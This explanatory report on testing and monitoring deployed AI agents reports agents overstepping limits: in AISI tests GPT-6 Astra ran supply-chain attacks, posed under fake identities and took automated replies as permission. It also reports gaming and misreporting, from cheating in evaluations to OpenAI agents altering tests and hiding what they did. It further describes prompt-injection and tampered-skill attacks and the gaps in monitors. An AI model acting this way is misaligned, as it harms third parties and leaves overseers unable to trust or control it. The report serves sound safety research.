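An average score also doesn't show how an agent's failures are distributed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adopts four criteria from industries where failures can kill people. *Consistency* is whether the agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. *Robustness* is whether it copes when conditions get worse, for example when a payment service is slow. *Predictability* is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and *safety* is how bad the consequences are when it does. Greater capability does not automatically improve these properties, so evaluators have to measure them separately.

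One measure of consistency, written pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. Two refund agents might both decide 90% of emails correctly. If one always gets the same 180 of the 200 emails right, its pass^8 is 90%. If the other has a 90% chance of getting each email right on every attempt, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The shop can study the first agent's 20 failures and send similar emails to an employee. The second agent might get any email wrong, which its average score doesn't show.

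Predictability matters for the same reason, because an agent that can predict when it will fail can ask for help. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments, agents on average predicted higher scores than they got. Giving them more information about the task reduced this overconfidence, but having them write out their reasoning had almost no effect.

Even when a test is repeated, its scores do not show how the agent reached a result. Suppose the order look-up fails, and the refund agent refuses a claim without having seen the order. If refusal happens to be correct, the run gets full marks, although the trace would show the failed look-up and the guess. Chen and colleagues argue that evaluators must therefore examine the whole run, particularly because agents with tools can take shortcuts. Such shortcuts are common. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability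 evaluations.

Traces can also reveal faults in the benchmark itself. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven and flawed grading in seven. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The refund benchmark could easily have the same fault. If the right decision on 76 of the 200 emails is to refuse, and the grader checks only that no money has left the account, then an agent that does nothing would score 38%. A single trace with no tool calls would reveal this, as would running a do-nothing agent before any real one, which takes almost no effort.

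Caban argues that such errors compound. He writes the validity of a result as at most V₁ × V₂ × V₃, where the factors are the quality of the tasks, the simulated users and the grading. If these are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, at most 42% of the valid signal remains. He presents the formula as a rule of thumb, and he could not put a number on the quality of grading for any of the benchmarks he examined. The formula is a useful warning that careful grading cannot make up for bad tasks, but nobody can yet use it to correct a score.

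Chen and colleagues point out that the models evaluators use to read long traces need evaluation too. There is little evidence on how well these models work. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and in 26 of them found no figure for how much raters agreed beyond chance. He chose the papers partly to illustrate problems, so the share of papers without such a figure may be lower in the whole field.

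### Red-teaming the system

Even a benchmark of the whole agent covers only what its designers included. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes starting the search for failures before there is an agent to attack. It divides a system's life into seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and gives red teams questions for each. At the start, they ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. During design, they ask how components might interact unexpectedly and how users might come to rely on the system too much. Once the system is running, they check whether false alarms have led staff to ignore real ones.

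At the shop, asking during design whether the 100-euro limit applied to a payment or to an order would have exposed the split refund before anyone wrote any code. The paper also proposes that a weakness found in the model should prompt the team to re-examine the system around it, and that knowledge of how people use the system should guide the next tests of the model. It offers no experiment to show that teams who follow these proposals find more weaknesses, and it acknowledges that methods from cybersecurity may not carry over to systems that behave probabilistically.

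Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI gave the model a security exercise in a simulated environment to see whether it would stay within the permitted scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs it completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created false identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

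For these tests, AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model had also received a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed the attack. Unclear instructions may explain some of the behaviour, so AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. The 29.2% is therefore a rate for a difficult situation without the normal safeguards, and it can't be used to estimate how often the released product would do this. The difference between models is more informative, because AISI ran all three through the same simulation.

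Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even in runs where it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. A scorer that gave credit for asking permission would therefore have ranked Astra as the most careful of the three. A supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, so the result depends partly on how AISI simulated the human. Asking the model alone whether it may attack systems outside its scope would not have shown any of this behaviour.

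AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently, which is a form of evaluation awareness. AISI concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents only that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

Whole agents may be harder to fool than models alone, because they can inspect their environment. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment in which it ran an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its own research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Each tool that makes a test more realistic may also give the agent another way to discover that it is being tested. Such tools can also make the test more dangerous. In another AISI exercise,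 agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

AISI found information from past incidents valuable for assessing the model, but it says that detecting failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and unsolved problem. OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the release, saying that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

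### What a simulated environment leaves out

AISI's hardest network test to date gives an idea of how realistic a simulation can be. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built the network of a fictional research company, Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The agents had to gain control of the most protected part of the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

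This is strong evidence of ability, but unlike a real company, Zero Energy had no employees using the network, no security team to respond to an intrusion, no old and forgotten equipment, and no cloud services, on which most organisations now depend. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and a faulty router setting let the agents reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

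Other limits of the test may instead have made the agent look less capable than it is. AISI notes that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all have improved the results. In separate work, it found that allowing an agent more computation changes how capable it appears. A controlled test can therefore overstate or understate how dangerous an agent would be in use, and the error may be hard to estimate without evidence from outside the test.

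Simulated customers are a weak substitute for real ones. Caban describes a study that compared the two on τ-bench's retail tasks, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite than real people. Tests with them underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The agent also did consistently worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. The shop can reduce these errors by recruiting real people for its tests, but volunteers who pretend to have lost a parcel have no money at stake, so few of them will lie as persistently as someone trying to get 240 euros.

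A test also fixes the data at one moment. The shop's 200 emails come from the months before the test, so they contain nothing about the courier strike that starts in December or the faulty kettle that goes on sale in spring. The shop can add such emails only once it knows about these problems. It can copy its own database for the test, but it has to imitate other companies' systems, such as the payment provider's, from their documentation. If the provider changes how it reports a failed payment, the imitation will still report it the old way, and the agent will keep passing the test even if it can't handle the change.

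Long use is the hardest condition to reproduce. Wicaksono and colleagues built their test from four user messages. Wiedmann and colleagues limited every run to 20 minutes or less and excluded memory from their study. The median run of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, which is long for a test, but the agent pursued a single goal throughout. A shop's refund agent with a memory might handle thousands of customers over a year and take notes on many of them. The shop could replay a year of old emails in a weekend and see what accumulates in the agent's memory. But the customers in those emails were responding to employees' decisions, so once the agent decides a case differently, that customer's later emails no longer make sense as replies.

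## What can be recorded from a deployed agent, and who can see it

Once the refund agent is dealing with real customers, the shop has to rely on records to learn what the agent has done. Records contain only what somebody arranged to save, and several organisations, including the shop, each save only a part.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an agent to refund her 60 euros because her toaster arrived broken. The trace of the agent's run consists of *spans*, each covering one operation. A span typically holds the operation's start and end times, its input and output, and a reference to the span that triggered it, so that software can put the steps in order.

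The first span contains the customer's message. The second covers a model call, with the text that the harness assembled as input and a request to look up order 5512 as output. The third covers the look-up and contains the database's reply: one toaster, 60 euros, delivered four days ago. The next model call has the order in its input and outputs a refund request. The refund call has its own span, with the amount, the account and the payment service's reply, "accepted". The last span contains the message telling the customer that her money is on its way.

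An investigator could use such spans to explain some of the failures described earlier. In the case where the agent paid a second refund because the harness had shortened a long email thread, the recorded input to the model call would show that the March refund was missing from the thread. If the shop had kept only the length of each input to save space, the investigator would see that the model approved a bad claim but couldn't tell why.

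*Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (Moshkovich and Zeltyn, 2025) recommends recording model and tool calls along with other events, including database searches, messages between agents and human input. At the shop, a span for each approval could show how long the employee had the proposal open, which would give some idea of whether she was still reading proposals before approving them. When the paper was written, developers were extending OpenTelemetry, a common standard for software logs and traces, to cover agents, but there was no widely adopted convention for what an agent's trace should contain.

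The harness produces the trace, so the trace omits anything that happens outside the harness. The shop can also keep operating system and network records and check whether the money arrived, though each of these sources is incomplete too.

| Record | What it shows of the toaster refund | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Application spans | The email, the model calls, the tool calls and their replies | The refund script also copies the customer's details to a stranger's server |
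| Operating-system records | The programs that ran and the files they opened | The agent pays a claim it should have refused, using the right program |
| Network records | A connection to the payment service, with its time and size | The encrypted request asks for 600 euros instead of 60 |
| Outcome | 60 euros in the customer's account | The agent also read the orders of customers who had nothing to do with the claim |

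*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first failure. Agents can load *skills*, which are folders of instructions and scripts for a type of task. In the example, someone has tampered with a skill for checking citations, so that the agent runs a script that uploads the user's private keys before doing the expected check. The agent's log shows one tool call that finished successfully. *System calls* are the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or connect to a server. The operating system's record of these calls shows a program opening a private key and then contacting an unfamiliar server.

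Checks of the outcome miss the reading or copying of data because neither changes the original. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. The agent already had the correct data but uploaded it to a public website without authorisation so that it could cite a web address.

The outcome can also reveal a failure that is missing from the trace. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, point out that a run can finish without succeeding, as when a coding agent builds a program full of bugs. The toaster refund can end with "accepted" even if the customer's bank rejects the payment the next day. Software that searches logs for unusual patterns, a standard way of finding faults in ordinary programs, would find nothing unusual in this trace.

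### Linking the model's text to the computer's actions

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what an agent says it is doing and what the computer records. In the paper's example, a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up a program. While looking for documentation, the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and inserts a backdoor, a secret way into the program. The trace shows that a script ran successfully, and the operating system's records show a program writing to a file. A tidy-up without a backdoor would leave much the same records, so someone has to compare the task with the changes to the file to recognise the attack.

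"Intent" in this research means the text of the prompts and the model's responses. That text may be incomplete. The studies of evaluation awareness found that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and Bühler and colleagues note that some providers return the reasoning only in encrypted form. Comparing text with actions can expose an action that doesn't fit the stated plan, but it may miss a hidden aim if every step also makes sense as part of the task.

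AgentSight, built by Zheng and colleagues, collects both kinds of record without changing the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. Some of these programs copy the agent's exchanges with the model on the agent's own machine, before outgoing text is encrypted and after incoming text is decrypted. Others record when the agent, or any program it has started, launches another program, opens a file or makes a connection.

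AgentSight then uses three clues to link a response from the model to an action. It traces the action back through the chain of programs that led to it. It checks whether the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response. It also looks for file names, web addresses or commands that appear in both. A second model reads the combined record, explains what looks suspicious and gives a confidence score.

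Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, the agent took 3.4% longer to explore a collection of code, 4.9% longer to write new code and 0.4% longer to compile a program, an average of 2.9%. These figures are rough, because agents' running times vary a lot and three runs are few. They also cover only running time, not the cost of the second model's analysis.

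The evidence on detection consists of three case studies, each of which contained a problem to find. In the first, a project's instructions sent the agent to a web page with a hidden command to copy a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 recorded events into 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task. In the second, an agent kept repeating a failed web search, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, six coding agents working on the same project delayed each other by locking files. Zheng and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor how often AgentSight flags ordinary runs, so their study shows that linking the records can work but not how reliably.

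### Fixed rules for system calls

AgentSpy uses fixed rules instead of the second model. It runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine, records the system calls of the agent and every program it starts, and checks each call against the rules. The rules cover reading passwords and keys, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra privileges, and contacting servers that are not on an approved list. An alert gives the rule, the system call and the program that made the call. If a task needs an unusual server, the developer adds it to the list.

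Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on five attacks hidden in skills: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. They ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, for a total of 50 runs. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of these attacks. It raised no alert in the 32 runs where the agent did not carry out an attack, but 32 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

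AgentSpy caught every attack of the first four types and none of the four backdoors. The backdoor script changed a setting inside the agent's workspace, where the rules allow changes, and any harm would have come later. The detection rate of 78% therefore depends heavily on the mix of attacks in the test. Rules that examine one call at a time would also miss the split refund.

To measure the overhead, the researchers ran each of 12 combinations of task and model ten times with the recording tools and ten times without. None of the differences in running time was statistically significant, even where the median rose by almost a third, from 107 to 141 seconds. In 8 of the 12 combinations, the median run was faster with the tools, which must be chance, because recording takes extra computing. Bühler and colleagues calculate that confirming the differences they observed would take between 30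 and 18,200 runs per condition. The experiment could have detected a very large slowdown, but the true overhead might still be bigger than AgentSight's 2.9%.

AgentSpy also measures whether an agent works in the same way each time. It counts how often a run used each command, file and server, and converts the counts into shares. For two runs a and b, the similarity is

Σ min(pₐ, p_b) / Σ max(pₐ, p_b),

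where pₐ and p_b are the shares of the same item in each run. Suppose the refund agent makes two-thirds of its connections to the payment service and one-third to the courier in one run, and half to each in another. The smaller shares add up to 5/6 and the larger ones to 7/6, so the similarity is 5/7, or 0.71. AgentSpy averages this over commands, files and servers. For one OpenAI model, three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60, and sets that mixed in runs of a very different task had 0.30.

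Two of the researchers then read AgentSpy's reports on 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the benchmark's tests. They found activity unrelated to the task in 16 combinations, most often a connection to an online service. In six, the agent had read the files used for grading. In 15, it had reached the answer without some or all of the guidance supplied with the task, and in two of these it had run the benchmark's own solution. Some of this is harmless, such as looking around neighbouring folders, but a live agent that makes a connection nobody asked for may also send customer data over it.

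AgentSpy is mainly for auditing an agent before deployment. It lets an attack run to the end in an isolated machine, so every step leaves a record. An organization that applied the same rules to its live agent would want to block any call they forbid, and the record of the attack would end at that point.

### Rules, models and people as monitors

Fixed rules take little compute, give the same answer every time, and produce alerts that are easy to explain. They work best when an action is wrong regardless of the reason, such as a refund agent opening a file of passwords. They are of little use for judgments that depend on the details of a case, such as whether a customer's toaster arrived broken.

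A model can compare the customer's story with the order and the photographs she sent. But it may give different verdicts on the same trace or overlook a detail, and Bühler and colleagues warn that hostile text in a tool's output can mislead it. A model also isn't always necessary. In AgentSight's first case study, the second model flagged copying a system file as unrelated to building a program, but a simple rule against contacting unlisted servers would probably have caught the same attack.

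Human reviewers are needed when the standard itself is open to argument. The opinion piece *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a monitor flagging a bank's agent for how it treated a new client. A reviewer has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated, which takes knowledge of banking as well as of alerts. Reviewers are also easy to overload. The piece reports that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres suffer burnout.

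The shop could combine the three. A rule would check every refund, a model would read the traces the rule flagged and a random sample of the rest, and an employee would decide any cases still in doubt. Without the random sample, nobody would look at failures the rule missed. The rule should therefore flag generously, and the later checks would remove most of the false alarms.

Srikumar and Nguyen also answer the objection that companies should restrict agents instead of monitoring them. If the payment service applied its 100-euro limit to each order, it would stop the split refund without anyone reading a trace. They accept that such restrictions matter, but reply that restrictions work only against failures somebody has predicted, and that monitoring is for the rest. This holds when a model or a person reads traces without a fixed list of failures to look for, but monitoring by fixed rules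 also catches only what somebody has predicted.

### What monitoring costs

Srikumar and Nguyen cite an increase of over 20% in the cost of running a model with Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which check conversations for forbidden content in real time. The original version added 23% to the computing needed, but the figure is out of date for newer versions, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

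The team at Anthropic first built a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. It resisted attacks better than the original but used about 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of a larger one. The smaller one uses about a third as much compute per exchange, checks every exchange and passes on roughly 10%. On those figures, the two together use 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of the compute the larger one would use if it checked everything. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. The probe needs very little extra compute because the model has already produced that activity while writing its answer.

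The final system uses less than a fortieth as much computing as the single classifier they started from. The share of ordinary traffic affected also fell, from 0.38% with the original version to 0.05%. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that summarises Anthropic's results, puts the overhead at roughly 1% of computing for traffic to Claude Opus 4. That is consistent with 23% × 1.5 ÷ 40, which is about 0.9%.

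The overhead of monitoring an agent could still be much more than 1%. These classifiers look for information about weapons in conversations, which is a narrower task than deciding whether a series of actions was authorised. A probe also needs access to the model's internal activity, which the shop does not have if it rents the model from a provider. OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra outside the company for signs of misaligned behaviour. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI describes the computing required as significant, but gives no percentage.

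Storing these records is a separate expense. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank that logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call of its agents would soon find the cost impractical. They propose recording less about low-risk agents and more about those that could do serious damage. Moshkovich and Zeltyn suggest keeping a random sample of traces and recording more when something unusual happens.

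Sampling works well for tracking averages, such as how long customers wait, but poorly for catching a single serious failure. If the shop keeps one trace in a thousand, it has a 0.1% chance of having the one that shows the failure. It would do better to keep the short record of every refund call and save space on the long texts. Choosing what to keep matters more as agents do more. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or making transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

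### Who holds the records

Four parties each have different information about the toaster refund. The company that provides the model receives the text from the harness and produces the responses. It does the same for other shops, so it might notice the same fraudulent email arriving at twenty of them. The shop has the trace, the order database and the employee's decisions. The payment service knows which payments went through and which were disputed, but it hasn't seen the emails. The customer knows whether the toaster was broken.

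None of them could reconstruct the whole event alone. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found the same complaint at workshops with practitioners and in published papers. Model developers often don't know how businesses use their models unless the businesses tell them. Businesses can't see what an outside supplier's application does with their data. Employees may also use AI services through personal accounts, which leaves the employer with no record. The report lists who should be responsible for monitoring as an open question.

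Even a company that controls both the model and the agent may not monitor everything. METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents qualified for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The estimate counts only agents whose model matched or exceeded GPT-5.5.

Outsiders know much less. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. They looked for 45 facts about each agent, including how much it does without approval, what monitoring it has and whether its users can stop it in an emergency. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56%). They found published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30.

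The index measures only what developers disclose, because Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. A developer may monitor an agent carefully without saying so, and an outsider can't tell that agent from one with no monitoring.

Staufer and colleagues also found that nearly all of the 30 agents depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a few model providers may be well placed to notice a problem that affects many products. Most of the agents do not tell users or third parties by default that they are AI. The payment service may therefore not know that an agent requested the refund, which makes it harder for the service to look for errors typical of agents.

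### What practitioners find difficult

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers for the NIST report. They report over 250 participants, although their attendance figures of 33, 26 and 157 add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by subject and arrived at six categories of monitoring.

*Functionality* monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and *operational* monitoring checks whether the service stays available. *Human factors* covers how people and the system work together, *security* covers attacks and misuse, *compliance* covers laws and rules, and *large-scale impacts* covers the wider effects on people. At the shop, wrong refunds fall under functionality, and the fact that the employee stopped reading falls under human factors. Human factors accounted for a larger share of the workshop comments than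 of the literature, and security for a smaller share. Researchers may therefore have paid too little attention to problems like the employee's.

Many of the barriers are not technical. Participants said that they lacked agreed standards, were often unsure what to monitor, and did not always have a plan for responding to alerts. Qualified staff were hard to find. Customers did not always want to pay for monitoring, and companies had little reason to publish their own incidents.

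Another barrier is that the right answer often becomes known late or never. If a customer lies convincingly about a broken toaster, the shop may never find out, and its records will list the refund as correct. The benchmark emails, by contrast, are already labeled with the right decision.

The report is a collection of opinions. It doesn't show how common each barrier is or how much harm monitoring prevents, but it is a useful list of what a monitoring plan has to deal with.

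Privacy is one of the hardest problems. A full trace of the refund agent contains customers' names, addresses and complaints. Removing the names may not be enough, because times and details of an agent's activity can still identify a person. One option is to publish only summaries of many conversations, but a summary doesn't help explain why one customer received the wrong refund. The shop would do better to follow Srikumar and Nguyen's proposal and decide in advance what to log, who may read it and how long to keep it. For example, it could let two people read full traces and delete the traces after a fixed period, though it would then be unable to investigate a problem discovered later.

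**Fragmented logs** are partly a technical problem. Even within one company, different parts of a system may keep separate records that are hard to combine. Srikumar and Nguyen call for a shared format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and which data it accessed. If the shop's order number also appeared in the payment service's log, an investigator could match the two records quickly. But companies using a shared format would still not be obliged to share their logs, and some may be unable to. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally pass on without consent, or information it has promised business customers to keep confidential. The shop could ask for access in its contract with the payment service, though a small shop may have little bargaining power.

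**Models outside the developer's reach** are even harder to monitor. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer receives no records from it. One workshop participant said that such models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A business that runs one can still record what its agent does if it wants to. Two of the models that Bühler and colleagues ran under AgentSpy had published weights, and the recordings needed no help from the developers. But a criminal who runs the model himself has no wish to keep records, and the remaining evidence would be with the services he uses, such as email providers and banks. This makes testing before the weights are published much more important.

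### Legal duties to monitor

The European Union's AI Act requires some monitoring, mainly of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Srikumar and Nguyen cite its requirement that humans can effectively oversee these systems. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. Under Article 26, a business that uses the system must monitor its operation and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

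An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty under Article 55 to track and report serious incidents.

A refund agent probably does not count as high-risk. The shop could then choose how closely to monitor it, as long as it followed data-protection law.

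## Studies of agents in real use

The people using an agent mostly determine how long they leave it alone, which of its actions they check and which tools they give it. A test can't measure these choices, because the tester makes them in advance. Anthropic and UK AISI have studied them through usage and download records, and OpenAI has searched the records of its own staff's agents for misbehaviour. METR has run an experiment on whether AI tools save their users time.

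### How long people let a coding agent work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. One comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from beginning to end. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on Claude. Anthropic could see each call and the text before it, but could not reliably link separate requests into sessions.

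Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before stopping, whether because it had finished, had a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suspects that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product all contributed. After mid-January the 99.9th percentile fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled. Such a figure can change because people change their habits or because different people start using the product, and Anthropic could measure only the combined effect.

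Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

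That is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have trusted the agent more from the start. The study also doesn't measure how many mistakes users let through, which is what the refund shop would most want to know about the employee who stopped reading.

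Claude rated the tool calls made by the customers' agents. By its ratings, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a human involved in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for human involvement are probably lower.

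The 0.8% is also less reassuring than it looks, because it is a share of tool calls. A coding agent that edits a hundred files counts a hundred times, while the toaster refund took only two calls, one of which moved money. Anthropic left out groups of similar actions that too few customers performed, so unusual uses don't appear. It also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and it believes that many of the riskiest were security tests.

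Anthropic compares its figures with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable, but concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. However, few businesses would let an agent work unsupervised on tasks it fails half the time.

### What OpenAI's monitor flagged

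OpenAI looked for failures directly by monitoring the coding agents its employees use, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026). Over about five months, the model GPT-5.4 Thinking read the records of tens of millions of runs, including the agents' written reasoning, and assigned each run a severity level within 30 minutes of it finishing. Shapiro wrote the article with help from an AI model, but SecurityBrief New Zealand reports the same totals.

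Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from custom or local set-ups, escaped the monitor. METR's lower estimate of coverage counts only agents with more capable models, so the two figures describe different traffic. OpenAI sorted what it found by frequency:

| OpenAI's category | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Common (under 1% of traffic) | Working around a restriction, misreporting what the agent did, or leaving its doubts out of the answer |
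| Uncommon | Asking for confirmation it doesn't need, or altering a test so that faulty code passes |
| Rare but severe | Trying to send data to an unapproved service, or deleting data and stopping programs without permission |
| Very rare (a handful of cases each) | Following instructions hidden in retrieved text, or trying to give instructions to a monitor |
| No confirmed case | Deliberate underperformance, sabotage, or scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own |

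"Under 1%" is a loose limit, since 1% of 20 million runs would be 200,000. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, and none triggered the highest level. Many of the 1,000 came from OpenAI's own red-team tests, so they don't give a rate for ordinary work either.

The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported through internal channels, and others that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but the failures that employees notice are probably the obvious ones. OpenAI says it can't yet estimate how many failures the monitor misses in ordinary traffic. In a separate test, the monitor caught every attempt by an agent to slip sabotage into OpenAI's code, but OpenAI considers that test unrealistically easy. So although no scheming has been confirmed, the monitor may have missed some.

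OpenAI also found that its agents were prone to work around restrictions to finish what the user had asked for, particularly when the request unintentionally encouraged it. In several cases the developer's instructions had encouraged it too. After OpenAI rewrote those instructions, the behaviour became less frequent but did not disappear.

### The growth of tools that act

The figures Srikumar and Nguyen cite for the growing share of agents' tools that act directly are actually shares of downloads. They come from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from UK AISI and the University of Oxford. The study examined tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers package these tools in small programs called MCP servers.

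Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers, dating from November 2024 to February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into tools that read data, analyse it or change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen experts checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein used monthly downloads, available for 3,854 of the servers, as a proxy for use. By this measure, tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of use, though UK AISI gives the starting share as 24% in its summary. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

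A download shows only that somebody installed a server, perhaps automatically on a new machine, and not that an agent used any particular tool. The 3,854 servers have an average of 11 tools each, and a person who installs one may want only the tool that reads data. The count also leaves out servers that people use remotely and the ready-made connections in chatbots. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out, not what businesses rely on.

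Atlassian, which makes project management software, reports by contrast that nearly a third of actual calls to its MCP tools write data. This covers only one company's products, so it doesn't refute the 65%, but it suggests that the mix of tools people install can differ from the mix their agents use. The starting share is also uncertain. Downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million over the period UK AISI describes, so the early share reflects a small group of enthusiasts, who may have wanted different tools from the people who came later.

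The study is more convincing as an early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added one to their chatbots. Most action tools were for tasks with moderate consequences, but Stein also found fast growth in tools for financial transactions. He tracked these in a trial with the UK's financial authorities. A regulator that sees payment tools spreading can ask who is using them before an agent causes financial losses.

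### METR's trial of developers

None of these studies can show whether people do better with an agent than without one. METR tried to measure this in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed the tools had made them faster, and their estimates of the effect were too favourable by about 40 percentage points.

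The economist Anders Humlum told Fortune that earlier research had relied on workers' own reports or on narrow, self-contained tasks, while skilled people's real work is often harder to hand over to AI. Experienced developers may also know how to solve a problem already, while the AI tool has to work it out.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task time in either group.

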